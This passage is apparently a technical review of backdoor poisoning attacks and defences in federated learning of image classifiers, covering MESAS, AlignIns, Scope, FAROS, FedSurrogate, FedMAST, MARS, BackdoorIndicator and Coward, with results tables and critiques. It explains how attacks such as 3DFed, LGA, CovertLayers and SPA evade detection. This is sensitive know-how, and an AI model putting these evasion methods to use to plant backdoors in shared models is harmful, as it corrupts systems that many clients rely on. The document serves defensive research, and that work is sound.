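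COUNT is also hard to train against. It depends only on the sign of each change, and the sign function is flat except at zero, so its gradient cannot guide training. When Krauß and Dmitrienko tried to evade MESAS themselves, they matched COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX together, but the backdoor showed up in VAR and COUNT. In a few runs they also matched VAR, with a severe loss of main-task accuracy, but they never matched COUNT.

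#### What AutoAdapt changes

AutoAdapt weakens the argument that an attacker cannot satisfy many metrics at once. It met almost all of its 28 limits on cosine and Euclidean distance, so a large number of measurements does not by itself stop an attacker. But training can follow the gradient of both distances, but not of COUNT. Krauß and colleagues did not try AutoAdapt on MESAS, so nobody has shown that it can match all six metrics.

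However, the flat sign function hinders only one method of searching, and a suitable update may still exist. An attacker might train with a smooth approximation of the sign function instead. MESAS's tests may protect better than its choice of metrics, because they compare how values spread on each side of the median and so could expose AutoAdapt's models, which bunch at the edge of the honest range.

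#### Honest clients and the significance level

MESAS replaces fixed limits on the metrics with a significance level, which the operator still has to choose. Krauß and Dmitrienko used 0.0001 for IID data, 0.001 for moderately uneven data and 0.03 for the very uneven data in the table, and they acknowledge that new tasks may need new values. To choose correctly, a server would have to know how uneven the clients' data are, but it cannot see those data.

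The highest setting, 0.03, also makes false alarms more likely. Each test should give a significant result on honest data about 3% of the time. The six whole-model metrics need 18 tests in every pass, so if the tests were independent, about 42% of passes on honest data would give at least one significant result. The tests overlap, which lowers this figure, but testing every layer raises it.

Krauß and Dmitrienko do not report a false-positive rate for the very uneven data in their main results. In a milder non-IID test, MESAS produced the same accuracy and attack success rate as averaging the updates of all the honest clients and only those clients, which suggests that it rejected none of them. But it rejected nine of the 11 honest clients in one IID test, where the backdoor's trigger appeared only on training images already in the target class. Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute this to one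 honest client with unusual values, which left only ten typical honest clients out of 20 clients in total, and so no majority.

MESAS's designers tested it against nine kinds of poisoning, but not against CerP, 3DFed or DarkFed. In the later RING experiments on MNIST, even malicious clients that simply left out the privacy noise almost always succeeded against MESAS, although their updates should have been shorter than the others. MESAS's success against an attacker who knows its code may therefore depend on its designers' test conditions.

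### Overall direction and the signs of large changes (AlignIns)

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, argue that lengths and distances are of little use for detecting a stealthy backdoor, because the attacker must preserve the main task and so sends an update of ordinary size. Their defence, AlignIns, measures the direction of updates in two ways.

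The coarse measure is the cosine between the client's update and the current global model:

$$\omega_i = \cos(\Delta_i,\ G^t).$$

The finer measure looks at the signs of individual changes. The server takes a vote among the clients on whether each weight should rise or fall, which gives a principal sign $p_j$ for every weight $j$. It then takes the set $T_i$ of the $k$ weights that client $i$ changed most, and calculates the share on which the client agrees with the vote:

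$$p = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_i)\Big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\big|\{\,j \in T_i : \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{i,j}) = p_j\,\}\big| .$$

By default, $k$ is 30% of all weights. Xu and colleagues leave out the rest because there are so many unimportant weights that their signs would obscure those of the important ones. The server rejects a client if either measure is more than one standard deviation above or below the median. It clips the remaining updates to their median norm and averages them.

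The vote is unreliable on weights where honest clients disagree. In the earlier three-weight example, the honest updates were (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and the disguised malicious ones were (3, 1, 2) and (3, −1, 2). Only one honest client changes the third weight, so the two attackers decide the vote on it. If $k$ is 2, both attackers agree with the vote on all their large changes, while two of the three honest clients agree on only half of theirs. The sign test would reject those two honest clients and keep the attackers. This case is extreme because it has only three weights and 40% of the clients are malicious, but real honest clients can also disagree about weights that matter to a backdoor.

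#### Results by its designers and by others

Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The attacks were plain poisoning, DBA and Neurotoxin, which plants the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change so that later training does not erase it. The average attack success rate was 1.77% under AlignIns and 53.57% under plain averaging. Without an attack, AlignIns lowered main-task accuracy by about one point. Against F3BA, an attack that tunes its trigger, AlignIns also did better than the defences they compared it with.

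Much of the protection came from clipping. On the non-IID data, plain poisoning succeeded 94.07% of the time when the server used only the sign test and 77.58% when it used only the cosine test. Using both lowered the rate to 47.04%, and also clipping the remaining updates lowered it to 1.70%. The two direction tests therefore identified some of the attackers, but the server also had to limit the magnitude of updates to stop the backdoor. On the IID data, either direction test was enough on its own.

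In the main experiments, the attacker did not know which defence the server used. Xu and colleagues treat attacks tailored to AlignIns as outside their main scope and cover them in an appendix. They did not test AlignIns against CerP, 3DFed or DarkFed.

AlignIns has a strict rule for rejecting clients. If honest values were normally distributed, 32% of honest clients would lie more than one standard deviation from the median on each measure, and with two independent measures the server would reject 53% of them. Xu and colleagues' main results do not report how many honest clients AlignIns rejected, but Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FedSurrogate* while testing their own defence. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, AlignIns rejected 40% to 42% of honest clients but only 31% to 35% of malicious ones. Against AlignIns on this data, plain poisoning succeeded 87.76% of the time and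 Neurotoxin 93.23%. AlignIns worked much better on CIFAR-100, where it rejected at least 95.8% of malicious clients and between 6% and 29% of honest ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10. Both teams used 20 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and the same degree of unevenness in how data was distributed among clients. But the networks differed, and Abacha and colleagues' malicious clients trained for five passes over their data while honest clients trained for two. CHAMP had also defeated AlignIns on Fashion-MNIST.

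### Enlarging hidden differences (Scope and FAROS)

AlignIns ignores small changes. Scope, published in 2025, instead transforms every update so that large changes count for more. It targets constrained attacks such as constrain-and-scale. Hu and colleagues describe its steps. The server normalises the updates dimension by dimension and then raises each normalised value $g$ to a power $\varphi$ while keeping its sign:

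$$g^{*} = |g|^{\varphi}\,\operatorname{sgn}(g).$$

Suppose the normalised changes to two weights are 0.9 and 0.3, so the first is three times as large as the second. Raising both to the power $\varphi = 2$ gives 0.81 and 0.09, and the ratio rises to nine. A backdoor that depends on a few unusually large changes will then have more effect on the cosine between updates. Finally, Scope groups the updates by cosine distance, starting from a single update that it treats as representative.

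Raising the values to a power exposes a backdoor only if normalisation has first reduced the changes that all clients share. In the three-weight example, squaring the raw values would raise the cosine between the malicious update (3, 1, 2) and the honest update (3, 1, 0) from 0.85 to 0.91, because the largest value in both belongs to the main task.

The power is the fixed sensitivity setting that Hu and colleagues criticise in Scope. They also point out that the single starting update may be the wrong one. Their defence, FAROS, chooses the power anew in each round. It measures the cosine distance of every normalised update from the average of them all, takes the variance $D_t$ of those distances and sets

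$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-\kappa D_t},$$

where the operator chooses $\varphi_{\max}$ and $\kappa$. When the distances vary little, Hu and colleagues suspect a stealthy attack, so the power is close to its maximum. When they vary widely, the power approaches 1 and the transformation does almost nothing, which protects honest clients with unusual data. With $\varphi_{\max} = 2$, for example, the power falls from 2 to 1.37 as $\kappa D_t$ rises from 0 to 1.

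FAROS also replaces the single starting point with a core set, the few clients whose scaled updates have the smallest total cosine distance to all the others. It averages the core set's scaled updates and accepts a fixed number of clients closest to that average. Because this number is fixed, the server rejects clients even when nobody is attacking.

The attacker can influence both steps. A malicious client that sends an unusual update, like 3DFed's decoys, can increase $D_t$ and make the server less sensitive to updates from other malicious clients. The core set favours the most central updates, as Krum does, so it could admit malicious updates from the several imitating attacks that produce updates more central than honest ones. Hu and colleagues did not test either possibility.

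The attacker in the FAROS tests knew how the server averaged updates but did not adapt to the defence. The attacks were model replacement, constrain-and-scale and edge-case PGD, which trains on rare inputs and repeatedly pulls the model back to within a set distance of the global model. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for the two constrained attacks on non-IID data.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10, edge-case PGD | EMNIST, edge-case PGD |
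|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 13.88 | 63.65 | 88.37 |
| Multi-Krum | 26.76 | 56.71 | 29.97 |
| Scope | 4.56 | 5.12 | 16.12 |
| FAROS | 3.43 | 2.67 | 3.78 |

Scope and FAROS both greatly weakened edge-case PGD. Constrain-and-scale hardly worked even without a defence, so the first column is a weak test.

FAROS's advantage over Scope is uncertain because the paper's text and tables disagree. The text gives 4.67% for one result, but the table has 2.67%. For EMNIST, the text has 5.78% and 6.12%, but the table has 3.78% and 16.12%. In a separate test of the components against edge-case PGD, the adaptive power and the core set each did worse alone than Scope. Combined, they did better, with an attack success rate of 4.42% compared with Scope's 6.02%, but this difference is smaller than some of the discrepancies between the text and the tables.

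Hu and colleagues report no false-positive rates for either defence. Their tests did not include CerP, DarkFed or 3DFed, although they describe 3DFed as an advanced attack.

### Measuring where clients disagree (FedSurrogate)

The LP attack poisons only the few layers that carry most of the backdoor, so a statistic for the whole update consists mostly of honest values. Abacha and colleagues designed FedSurrogate to find such layers and compare clients there. The server cannot test layers for the backdoor as the LP attacker does, because it does not know the trigger, so FedSurrogate looks for layers on which clients disagree most. For each layer $l$, it calculates the average cosine distance between all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of clients:

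$$d_l = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\Delta_i^{(l)}, \Delta_j^{(l)}\big)\Big).$$

The five layers with the highest values become that round's critical layers. The server clusters the clients by their updates to these layers and provisionally trusts the largest cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients.

FedSurrogate's next stage corrects earlier mistakes by removing outliers from the trusted group and restoring some of the suspects. It scores each client by comparing two things in a fixed set of deeper layers: the difference between the client's weights and the average, and the direction of the average update. It then averages each client's score over rounds. The paper's account of this stage is inconsistent. It describes high scores as a sign of honesty, but the rules remove trusted clients with unusually high scores and restore suspects with low ones.

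FedSurrogate then repairs the updates that remain suspect instead of discarding them. It replaces their critical layers with those of the most similar trusted client, keeps the other layers and gives the result a weight of 0.3 in the average. If four of 20 clients are malicious and the server identifies exactly those four, their remaining layers have about 7% of the total weight instead of 20%.

Disagreement between clients' updates is an imperfect sign of a backdoor, since the updates of clients with different classes of images will also differ in some layers. If the server picks those layers and the backdoor is in others, replacing them leaves the backdoor in place, though with less weight.

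#### False positives and attackers who know the defence

The main tests used non-IID data and the same three kinds of attack as the AlignIns experiments. The table shows the results, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 when four of the 20 clients used plain poisoning.

| Server's rule | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients rejected | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 99.8 | 31.9 | 1.91 | 83.24 |
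| AlignIns | 33.5 | 40.3 | 87.76 | 87.79 |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8 | 9.1 | 1.59 | 87.92 |

FedSurrogate stopped the backdoor about as well as FLAME but wrongly flagged far fewer honest clients, and its model was almost five percentage points more accurate than FLAME's. Its false-positive rate was between 1.1% and 9.1% across the four image datasets and three attacks.

Abacha and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the whole defence, using the LP attack and two attacks of their own. The first of their own trains every layer to point in a similar direction to an honest update. The second does the same, then keeps the backdoor only in the layers that match most closely. No attack succeeded more than 2.54% of the time. The LP attack was the hardest to separate from honest clients. On CIFAR-10, the server caught 95.5% of its updates but also rejected 16.4% of honest clients, which contradicts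 the paper's claim that fewer than 10% are rejected under every attack.

The two attacks built for this test imitate only the direction of honest updates. They do not steer the server towards the wrong layers or try to build up a good score over many rounds, so they do not make full use of the attacker's knowledge of the defence. The defence also failed before half of the clients were malicious, the limit its designers assume. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, then rose to 15.32% at 40% and 74.94% at 45%. Abacha and colleagues did not test CerP, 3DFed or DarkFed.

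### Combining current and past evidence (FedMAST)

FedMAST takes the use of several metrics furthest. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, start from the idea that an attacker who hides one sign of a backdoor will leave another. The server calculates 22 features of each update, covering its length, its direction, the division of change among layers, the shape of the distribution of changes, and agreement with other clients in particular layers. It expresses each feature $x$ as a distance from the round's median:

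$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} .$$

The MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort. The server combines these distances into three scores. The round score rises if a client is unusual on related features in the current round, and the history score compares the client with updates the server accepted earlier. The squeeze score combines pairs of features that an attacker would find difficult to control together:

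$$D_{\text{squeeze}}(i) = \max_{(a,b)} \sqrt{z_{i,a}^2 + z_{i,b}^2} .$$

One pair consists of the update's direction and the structure of its change to the final layer. Two moderate deviations of 2.5 combine to 3.5, so a client can stand out on a pair without standing out on either feature. Subramanian and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the two features fit together, but the formula measures only the combined size of the deviations, so it gives the same score whether or not they usually occur together.

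The server normally rejects a client that is an outlier on at least two of the three scores. To detect slow drift, the server also uses a spectral test, which measures how much of a layer's change lies in one dominant pattern, based on the layer's singular values, and averages the result over a client's successive appearances. The average keeps the sign of each deviation, so small deviations in the same direction add up while random ones mostly cancel. When a round looks suspicious, the server takes the median of each weight across the accepted clients instead of the average.

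#### Results on 3DFed and two layer-wise attacks

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with a small network and ten clients per round, three of them malicious in the 3DFed and LGA tests. The data were only mildly uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. The table gives percentages. Attack success rates are averages over the last 100 of 200 rounds, and the other columns cover the whole run.

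| Attack | Server's rule | Attack success rate | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DFed | AlignIns | 99.01 | 28.07 | 51.78 |
| 3DFed | FLAME | 85.34 | 20.27 | 19.23 |
| 3DFed | FedMAST | 1.17 | 0 | 9.82 |
| LGA | AlignIns | 100.00 | 53.83 | 65.21 |
| LGA | FLAME | 94.69 | 50.29 | 26.16 |
| LGA | FedMAST | 1.61 | 7.73 | 23.75 |

FedMAST rejected all of 3DFed's updates, and the round, squeeze and history scores each flagged all of them. 3DFed's feedback marks may have contributed to this, because several of FedMAST's features respond when a few changes are much larger than the rest.

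LGA gave the opposite result. Each of the three scores flagged less than 2% of its updates, while the spectral test flagged 89%. Without the spectral test, LGA's success rate during the attack rose from 1.18% to 24.14%. The spectral test therefore provided almost all the detection, despite the large number of features. The median also helped, since the server used it in 98% of the rounds when LGA was active.

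The spectral test flags only clients above the 85th percentile, so it can flag at most about 15% of those with enough history. If 20% of clients were malicious, as in most of the DarkFed experiments, and only this test could detect them, it would miss at least a quarter of them.

#### The CovertLayers attack

Subramanian and colleagues also built an attack, CovertLayers, to test their defence by extending the LP attack. The malicious client blends its poisoned critical layers with honest ones, adds noise to the other layers so that the change looks less concentrated, and moves the update's direction and length towards those of honest reference updates. If this weakens the backdoor too much, the client scales these changes back in stages. The attacker knows which kinds of features FedMAST examines, but not its thresholds, its stored history or the honest updates of the current round.

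With one malicious client per round, CovertLayers succeeded 98.70% of the time under AlignIns, 26.23% under FLAME and 0.95% under FedMAST. FedMAST rejected every malicious update and 14.65% of honest ones.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because CovertLayers did not reduce the signs of attack that it was supposed to reduce. The round and history scores each flagged 100% of its updates, and the squeeze score flagged 99.8%. These scores detected LGA far less well, although its designers did not build it with FedMAST in mind. An attack that combined LGA's layer-wise limits with an effort to avoid spectral drift would be a harder test, but Subramanian and colleagues leave attacks on the spectral test to future work.

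#### The clients that FedMAST keeps rejecting

When Subramanian and colleagues made the data more uneven in the LGA test, FedMAST rejected between 24% and 29% of honest updates. It repeatedly rejected the same clients. Across the six main attacks, five clients' data accounted for a third of all wrongful rejections but only 6.5% of honest appearances, and the server rejected those clients 69% of the time. In an LGA test with more uneven data, the five most frequently rejected honest clients did not have an unusual mix of classes, so an operator could not have used class mix to predict whom the defence would exclude. Main-task accuracy hardly changed, so an operator watching only accuracy would not notice the exclusion.

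In the main experiments, FedMAST also had 50 rounds of history from before any attack. In a test without that history, it accepted the constrain-and-scale updates in the first two rounds and rejected all 98 that followed.

The history is useful only if clients keep the same identity from round to round. An attacker who can enrol fake clients could replace one that has a bad record with a new one, which would not undergo the spectral test until its fifth appearance. Subramanian and colleagues have not tested the defence against such identity changes, against DarkFed, which relies on fake clients, or against CerP.

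## Defences that examine what the submitted model does

An attacker can make an update look ordinary as a vector, but the resulting model still has to give the target label when it receives the trigger. Some defences therefore try to judge how a submitted model reacts to inputs. DeepSight, for example, compares neuron activations. This is difficult because the server knows neither the trigger nor the target label and has none of the clients' data. MARS estimates from the weights how strongly each neuron could react to a trigger. BackdoorIndicator and Coward instead plant a signal in the global model before sending it out, then check how each client's training has affected that signal.

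### Scoring neurons by their sensitivity (MARS)

Wan and colleagues argue that size, distribution and similarity are only loosely connected with backdoors, which is why attackers can imitate them. They would prefer to measure how much the trigger changes the output of each neuron. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, they call this quantity backdoor energy:

$$E_k = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|F_k(x) - F_k(x \oplus \tau)\big\| .$$

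Here $F_k(x)$ is the neuron's output when the network receives input $x$, and $x \oplus \tau$ is the same input with the trigger. The server has neither $x$ nor $\tau$, so Wan and colleagues use an upper limit instead:

$$E_k \;\le\; \|f_k\|_{\text{Lip}}\ \prod_{i<l} \|f^{(i)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\ \ \mathbb{E}_x\,\|x - x\oplus\tau\| .$$

The Lipschitz constant, $\|f\|_{\text{Lip}}$, is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A neuron that multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results has a Lipschitz constant of 5, the length of its weight vector, so an input change of length 0.1 can alter its output by at most 0.5. The product covers the earlier layers, and the last factor is the size of the trigger. Both are the same for every neuron in a layer, so MARS drops them and scores each neuron by its own Lipschitz constant, which can be computed from the weights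 alone.

The server then works as follows:

1. It scores the neurons of every submitted model.
2. It keeps the highest 5% of scores in each layer, since a backdoor probably depends on few neurons, and joins them into one list per client.
3. It divides the clients into two clusters by comparing their lists.
4. If the centres of the two clusters are less than 0.03 apart, it accepts everyone. Otherwise it accepts only the cluster with the lower scores.

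The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which ignores the order of the scores. This is useful because different clients can store the same backdoor in different neurons. For two lists of equal length, the distance is the average gap between corresponding scores after both lists are sorted. Wan and colleagues give an example in which two backdoored models have the scores (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2), and an honest one has (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). By Euclidean distance, the first backdoored model is closer to the honest model (5.48) than to the other backdoored one (6.16). By Wasserstein distance, the two backdoored models are 0.4 apart and the honest one is at least 2 from either. In a test against CerP on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 10.03% with the Wasserstein distance and 88.15% with the Euclidean one.

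MARS never runs a submitted model, so it is closer to the weight statistics it criticises than its reasoning suggests. A Lipschitz constant limits how strongly a neuron can react to any change in its input, so a high value can have legitimate causes. Dropping the product is also exact only when comparing neurons within one model, but the server compares models from different clients, whose earlier layers differ. This error is probably small because the clients all start from the same global model, but the case for MARS depends on its experiments.

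#### Results against CerP and 3DFed

Wan and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with 20 selected per round, four of them malicious. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10. Their success rates include test images that already belong to the target class, so a model without a backdoor scores about 10%.

| Server's rule | CerP: malicious updates caught | CerP: attack success rate | 3DFed: malicious updates caught | 3DFed: honest updates rejected | 3DFed: attack success rate |
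|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 100 | 10.01 | 0 | 25.00 | 97.27 |
| FLAME | 100 | 10.59 | 2.50 | 55.63 | 97.50 |
| FoolsGold | 0 | 91.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 96.29 |
| DeepSight | 10.00 | 74.15 | 0 | 6.25 | 98.85 |
| MARS | 100 | 10.03 | 100 | 0 | 9.86 |

The 3DFed result is the strongest evidence for MARS. It also held on CIFAR-100, on MNIST (where MARS rejected 3.62% of honest updates) and on CIFAR-10 data much more uneven than in the main test. Even when 95% of clients were malicious, MARS identified every client correctly. FLAME also stopped 3DFed on CIFAR-100, but it rejected 31.25% of honest updates. Pruning each model's most sensitive neurons reduced 3DFed's success too, but lowered accuracy by up to 16 points. The paper describes pruning as the only method besides MARS that reduced 3DFed's success, which its own FLAME result contradicts.

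CerP was much less effective in these tests than in those of its designers, Lyu and colleagues. Multi-Krum caught all of its updates on all three datasets, and the attack's success rate on CIFAR-100 was 1.14%. Lyu and colleagues had reported 99.34% against Multi-Krum on the same dataset, also with four malicious clients among 20. The version of CerP that MARS stopped may therefore have been weaker than the original.

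Wan and colleagues did not test MARS against DarkFed. They also tested it on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but only against model replacement, because they could not get 3DFed or CerP to work there.

#### An attacker who lowers the scores

Wan and colleagues then tested an attacker that knew about MARS and added the sum of all neuron scores to its training loss as a penalty. With a light penalty, MARS still caught every malicious update. A heavier penalty pushed the malicious scores below the honest ones, so MARS accepted the malicious updates and rejected at least 97.5% of the honest ones. The resulting model gave the target label to every triggered image but classified only 10% of ordinary images correctly, about the accuracy of a model that always gives the same answer. An operator would notice such low accuracy.

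As a remedy, Wan and colleagues had the server accept the larger cluster instead of the one with lower scores. The change stopped the attack at every penalty weight they tried, but it brings back the assumption that most clients are honest, so the result with 95% malicious clients no longer applies.

The penalty always lowers scores, but an attacker who wants to blend in would try to match honest scores, as AutoAdapt does with distances. If the two groups' scores were close enough, the server would accept everyone, and choosing the larger cluster would not help. The experiment shows that training can move scores above or below honest ones, so the main obstacle would be keeping both the backdoor and the main task working. Wan and colleagues did not test an attack that matches honest scores.

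### Planting a signal that backdoor training preserves (BackdoorIndicator)

In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai (2024) proposed a test based on their finding that a backdoor survives longer if someone later plants another with the same target label. The server does not know the attacker's target label, so it plants a signal for every label before the clients train.

In *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the server takes out-of-distribution images, such as handwritten characters when the task is CIFAR-10. It assigns them the ten CIFAR-10 labels at random and briefly trains the global model to reproduce those labels. Honest clients' training tends to erase what the model learned from these images. A malicious client's training tends to preserve the part that matches its target label, because triggers are also unlike ordinary training data and the network represents triggers and these images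 similarly. When clients return their models, the server checks each label separately. If a model still gives a label to more than 95% of the images assigned that label, the server rejects the client and treats the label as the attacker's target.

The test does not compare clients with each other, so an attacker gains nothing by sending an update of typical length or direction. Its weakness is that neural networks often classify unfamiliar images confidently and with a bias towards certain classes. If an honest client's model labels every handwritten character "ship", it will match all the characters that the server happened to label "ship", and the server will reject the client even though its training did not preserve the server's labels.

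Li, Gu and colleagues found that BackdoorIndicator rejected between 23% and 31% of honest updates, depending on how uneven the data were, when the planted images were EMNIST characters and the task was CIFAR-10. They also found that planting random labels made the bias stronger and less stable from round to round, probably because similar images received different labels.

Studies disagree on how often BackdoorIndicator rejects honest updates. Wan and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with planted images from CIFAR-100, and it rejected no honest updates under model replacement and 0.63% under CerP. Li, Gu and colleagues used the same two datasets and found that it rejected 14.2%. Each group was presenting a rival defence, and the two groups used different attacks and numbers of clients.

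The papers agree more closely that BackdoorIndicator detects simple attacks. In Wan and colleagues' tests, it caught at least 90% of model replacement updates. It caught fewer than half of the updates from CerP, which succeeded about 72% of the time, and none from 3DFed, which succeeded at least 96% of the time. Wan and colleagues suspect that Li and Dai's finding holds only when the attacker trains without constraints. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the Coward paper's tests BackdoorIndicator caught 92% of updates from an attack that keeps its model within a fixed distance of the global one. Other features of CerP and 3DFed could matter more. CerP's tuned trigger leaves the model little to learn, so CerP's training may hardly affect the planted signal. 3DFed's noise may erase the signal much as honest training does.

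### Planting a signal that backdoor training erases (Coward)

Coward reverses the test. Li, Gu and colleagues found that planting a second backdoor with a different target label weakens the first much faster than ordinary training does. They attribute this to all triggers falling in the part of the network's internal space reserved for unfamiliar inputs. Backdoors with the same target label reinforce each other because they link this region to the same label, while backdoors with different labels interfere with each other.

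The server therefore plants a backdoor of its own, which the paper calls a watermark. It begins with unrelated images, as BackdoorIndicator does, but gives each of their classes a fixed label from the main task. It then adds a trigger of its own to a fifth of the images and gives all of these one watermark label. The server trains the global model on

$$\ell_{\text{server}} = \ell_{\text{base}} + \ell_{\text{mark}} + \lambda\,\|G - G^t\| ,$$

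where $\ell_{\text{base}}$ is the loss on the plain images, $\ell_{\text{mark}}$ is the loss on those with the server's trigger, and the last term keeps the new model $G$ close to the current one. When a client returns its model, the server runs it on the watermarked images and rejects the client if fewer than 5% of them still receive the watermark label.

Li, Gu and colleagues claim three improvements over BackdoorIndicator. The server now treats high accuracy on the planted images as a sign of honesty, so an overconfident model no longer makes the server suspect the client that submitted it. The server tests the link between its trigger and the watermark label, which depends less on how the model classifies unfamiliar images. The fixed labels also reduce the bias that random labels had increased.

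The table compares the two defences on strongly uneven data, with FLAME for reference. One client in 100 was malicious, and the server selected ten clients per round. The figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Server's rule | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates rejected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FLAME | 62.0 | 37.5 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | BackdoorIndicator | 93.0 | 31.0 | 24.2 |
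| CIFAR-10 | Coward | 99.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | FLAME | 5.0 | 32.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | BackdoorIndicator | 76.0 | 43.6 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Coward | 98.0 | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Coward rejected far fewer honest clients and caught more of the malicious ones. Against Chameleon, an attack designed to plant long-lasting backdoors, it caught more malicious updates than BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10 but ended with a higher attack success rate (26.1% compared with 8.4%). Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also about one percentage point lower under Coward than under BackdoorIndicator in the test shown in the table.

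Reversing the test reduces the bias problem but does not remove it. An honest model that labels every unfamiliar image "ship" passes only if "ship" is the watermark label or the server's trigger is strong enough to override the bias. Li, Gu and colleagues show examples in which the trigger was strong enough, but the share of honest updates rejected ranged from 4.0% to 17.8% when they varied the watermark label.

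#### When the attacker chooses the watermark's label

Coward's designers say it should struggle when the attacker's target label is also the watermark label, because backdoors with the same label support each other. Their main test used label 0 for the attack and 8 for the watermark. When they varied the watermark label, they tried 1 to 9 but not 0. On a ten-class task, an attacker who did not know the watermark label would have a one in ten chance of matching it if both labels were chosen at random. The server could change the watermark label between rounds, which Li, Gu and colleagues mention as future work.

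Coward's evaluation includes an attacker who guesses the watermark's label and plants an imitation watermark in its own model to pass the check. When the attacker guessed a new label every round, Coward caught 62.5% of its updates instead of 100%. But the imitation watermark also interfered with the attacker's backdoor, whose success rate fell from 98.9% to 73.9% on the malicious client's own model. On the global model, the success rate was only 22.9%.

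Li, Gu and colleagues did not test CerP, 3DFed or DarkFed. DarkFed would be worth testing because its fake clients train on unrelated images to reproduce the global model's scores. This could preserve whatever the server has planted, in which case Coward would classify a fake client as honest and BackdoorIndicator would flag it as malicious. 3DFed's noise might have the opposite effect. Checking for both effects, which the Coward paper suggests as future work, would therefore be harder to evade than either method alone.

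### Attacks that align internal features (DEFEAT and SPA)

Defences based on a model's reactions rely on the network responding differently to triggered and ordinary inputs. Some attacks try to reduce that difference during training. *DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who supplies a finished model to users, rather than one who takes part in federated training as a client. According to *TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026), DEFEAT adds constraints that keep the features (intermediate-layer outputs) of triggered images similar to those of clean images in every layer.

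*SPA* applies a related idea to federated learning. Its malicious client trains the model to give triggered images features like those of genuine images of the target class. If the target is "aeroplane", for instance, the last layers should receive similar features from a dog with the trigger and an ordinary aeroplane. The client does not train on false labels. A further loss term keeps the features of clean images close to those in the current global model, and the client also tunes the trigger.

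#### How much of the signal alignment can remove

The features of a triggered dog image must differ from those of a clean one in at least one layer, or the network would classify both as dogs. Wan and colleagues found that a backdoor did not work when attackers poisoned only the final, fully connected layer of an undefended model. They suggest that the earlier layers produced almost the same features for clean and triggered images, which left the last layer with too little difference to separate them. The success rate was 12.36% when the attackers also poisoned one block of earlier layers, 56.60% with two and 91.45% with three. Alignment can make the network's response to a trigger smaller or more ordinary, but it cannot remove that response from every layer.

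SPA's version fits this limit better than DEFEAT's because it makes the triggered dog resemble an aeroplane instead of a clean dog. The triggered dog's features then differ from the clean dog's about as much as two classes normally differ, so no neuron has to react unusually strongly. This undermines MARS's reasoning, but MARS may still detect the attack because it scores the weights and does not measure the reaction. MARS caught 99.19% of the updates from A3FL, which tunes its trigger, so a tuned trigger alone was not enough to escape it. It is unknown whether SPA's training leaves less trace in the weights, because the SPA paper appeared before MARS and does not test against it.

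Alignment is a more direct threat to the planted signals. BackdoorIndicator and Coward both rely on the attacker's trigger falling in the same region of the network's internal space as the server's unfamiliar images. If the trigger instead falls among ordinary aeroplane images, malicious training is unlikely to preserve BackdoorIndicator's labels or erase Coward's watermark.

*SPA* includes tests against BackdoorIndicator in which one of the 100 clients is malicious and the planted images are random noise. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

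| Dataset | Plain poisoning | A3FL | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.51 | 53.90 | 98.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 98.28 | 98.99 |
| GTSRB | 86.21 | 77.15 | 100.00 |

The CIFAR-10 result is consistent with feature alignment removing the signal. But on CIFAR-100, A3FL did almost as well without aligning any features, so a tuned trigger may be enough there. The GTSRB result is weak evidence because plain poisoning already succeeded 86.21% of the time. The choice of noise probably does not explain why BackdoorIndicator failed, because in the Coward paper's tests, noise made the defence reject more than half of honest updates, but it still caught at least 98% of malicious ones.

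Two further measurements, both missing from the main results, would settle how much alignment contributes. One is SPA's success rate with the same tuned trigger on an unpoisoned model, since the DPOT experiments showed that such triggers can mislead a clean model about half the time. The other is the share of SPA's updates that BackdoorIndicator accepted. *SPA* tested the attack with parts removed one at a time, but without a defence. With a fixed trigger, alignment succeeded 68.05% of the time on CIFAR-10, about the same as plain poisoning at 67.03%. Tuning the trigger raised alignment's success rate to 94.37%. These results show that tuning makes the backdoor stronger, but not that alignment makes it harder to detect.

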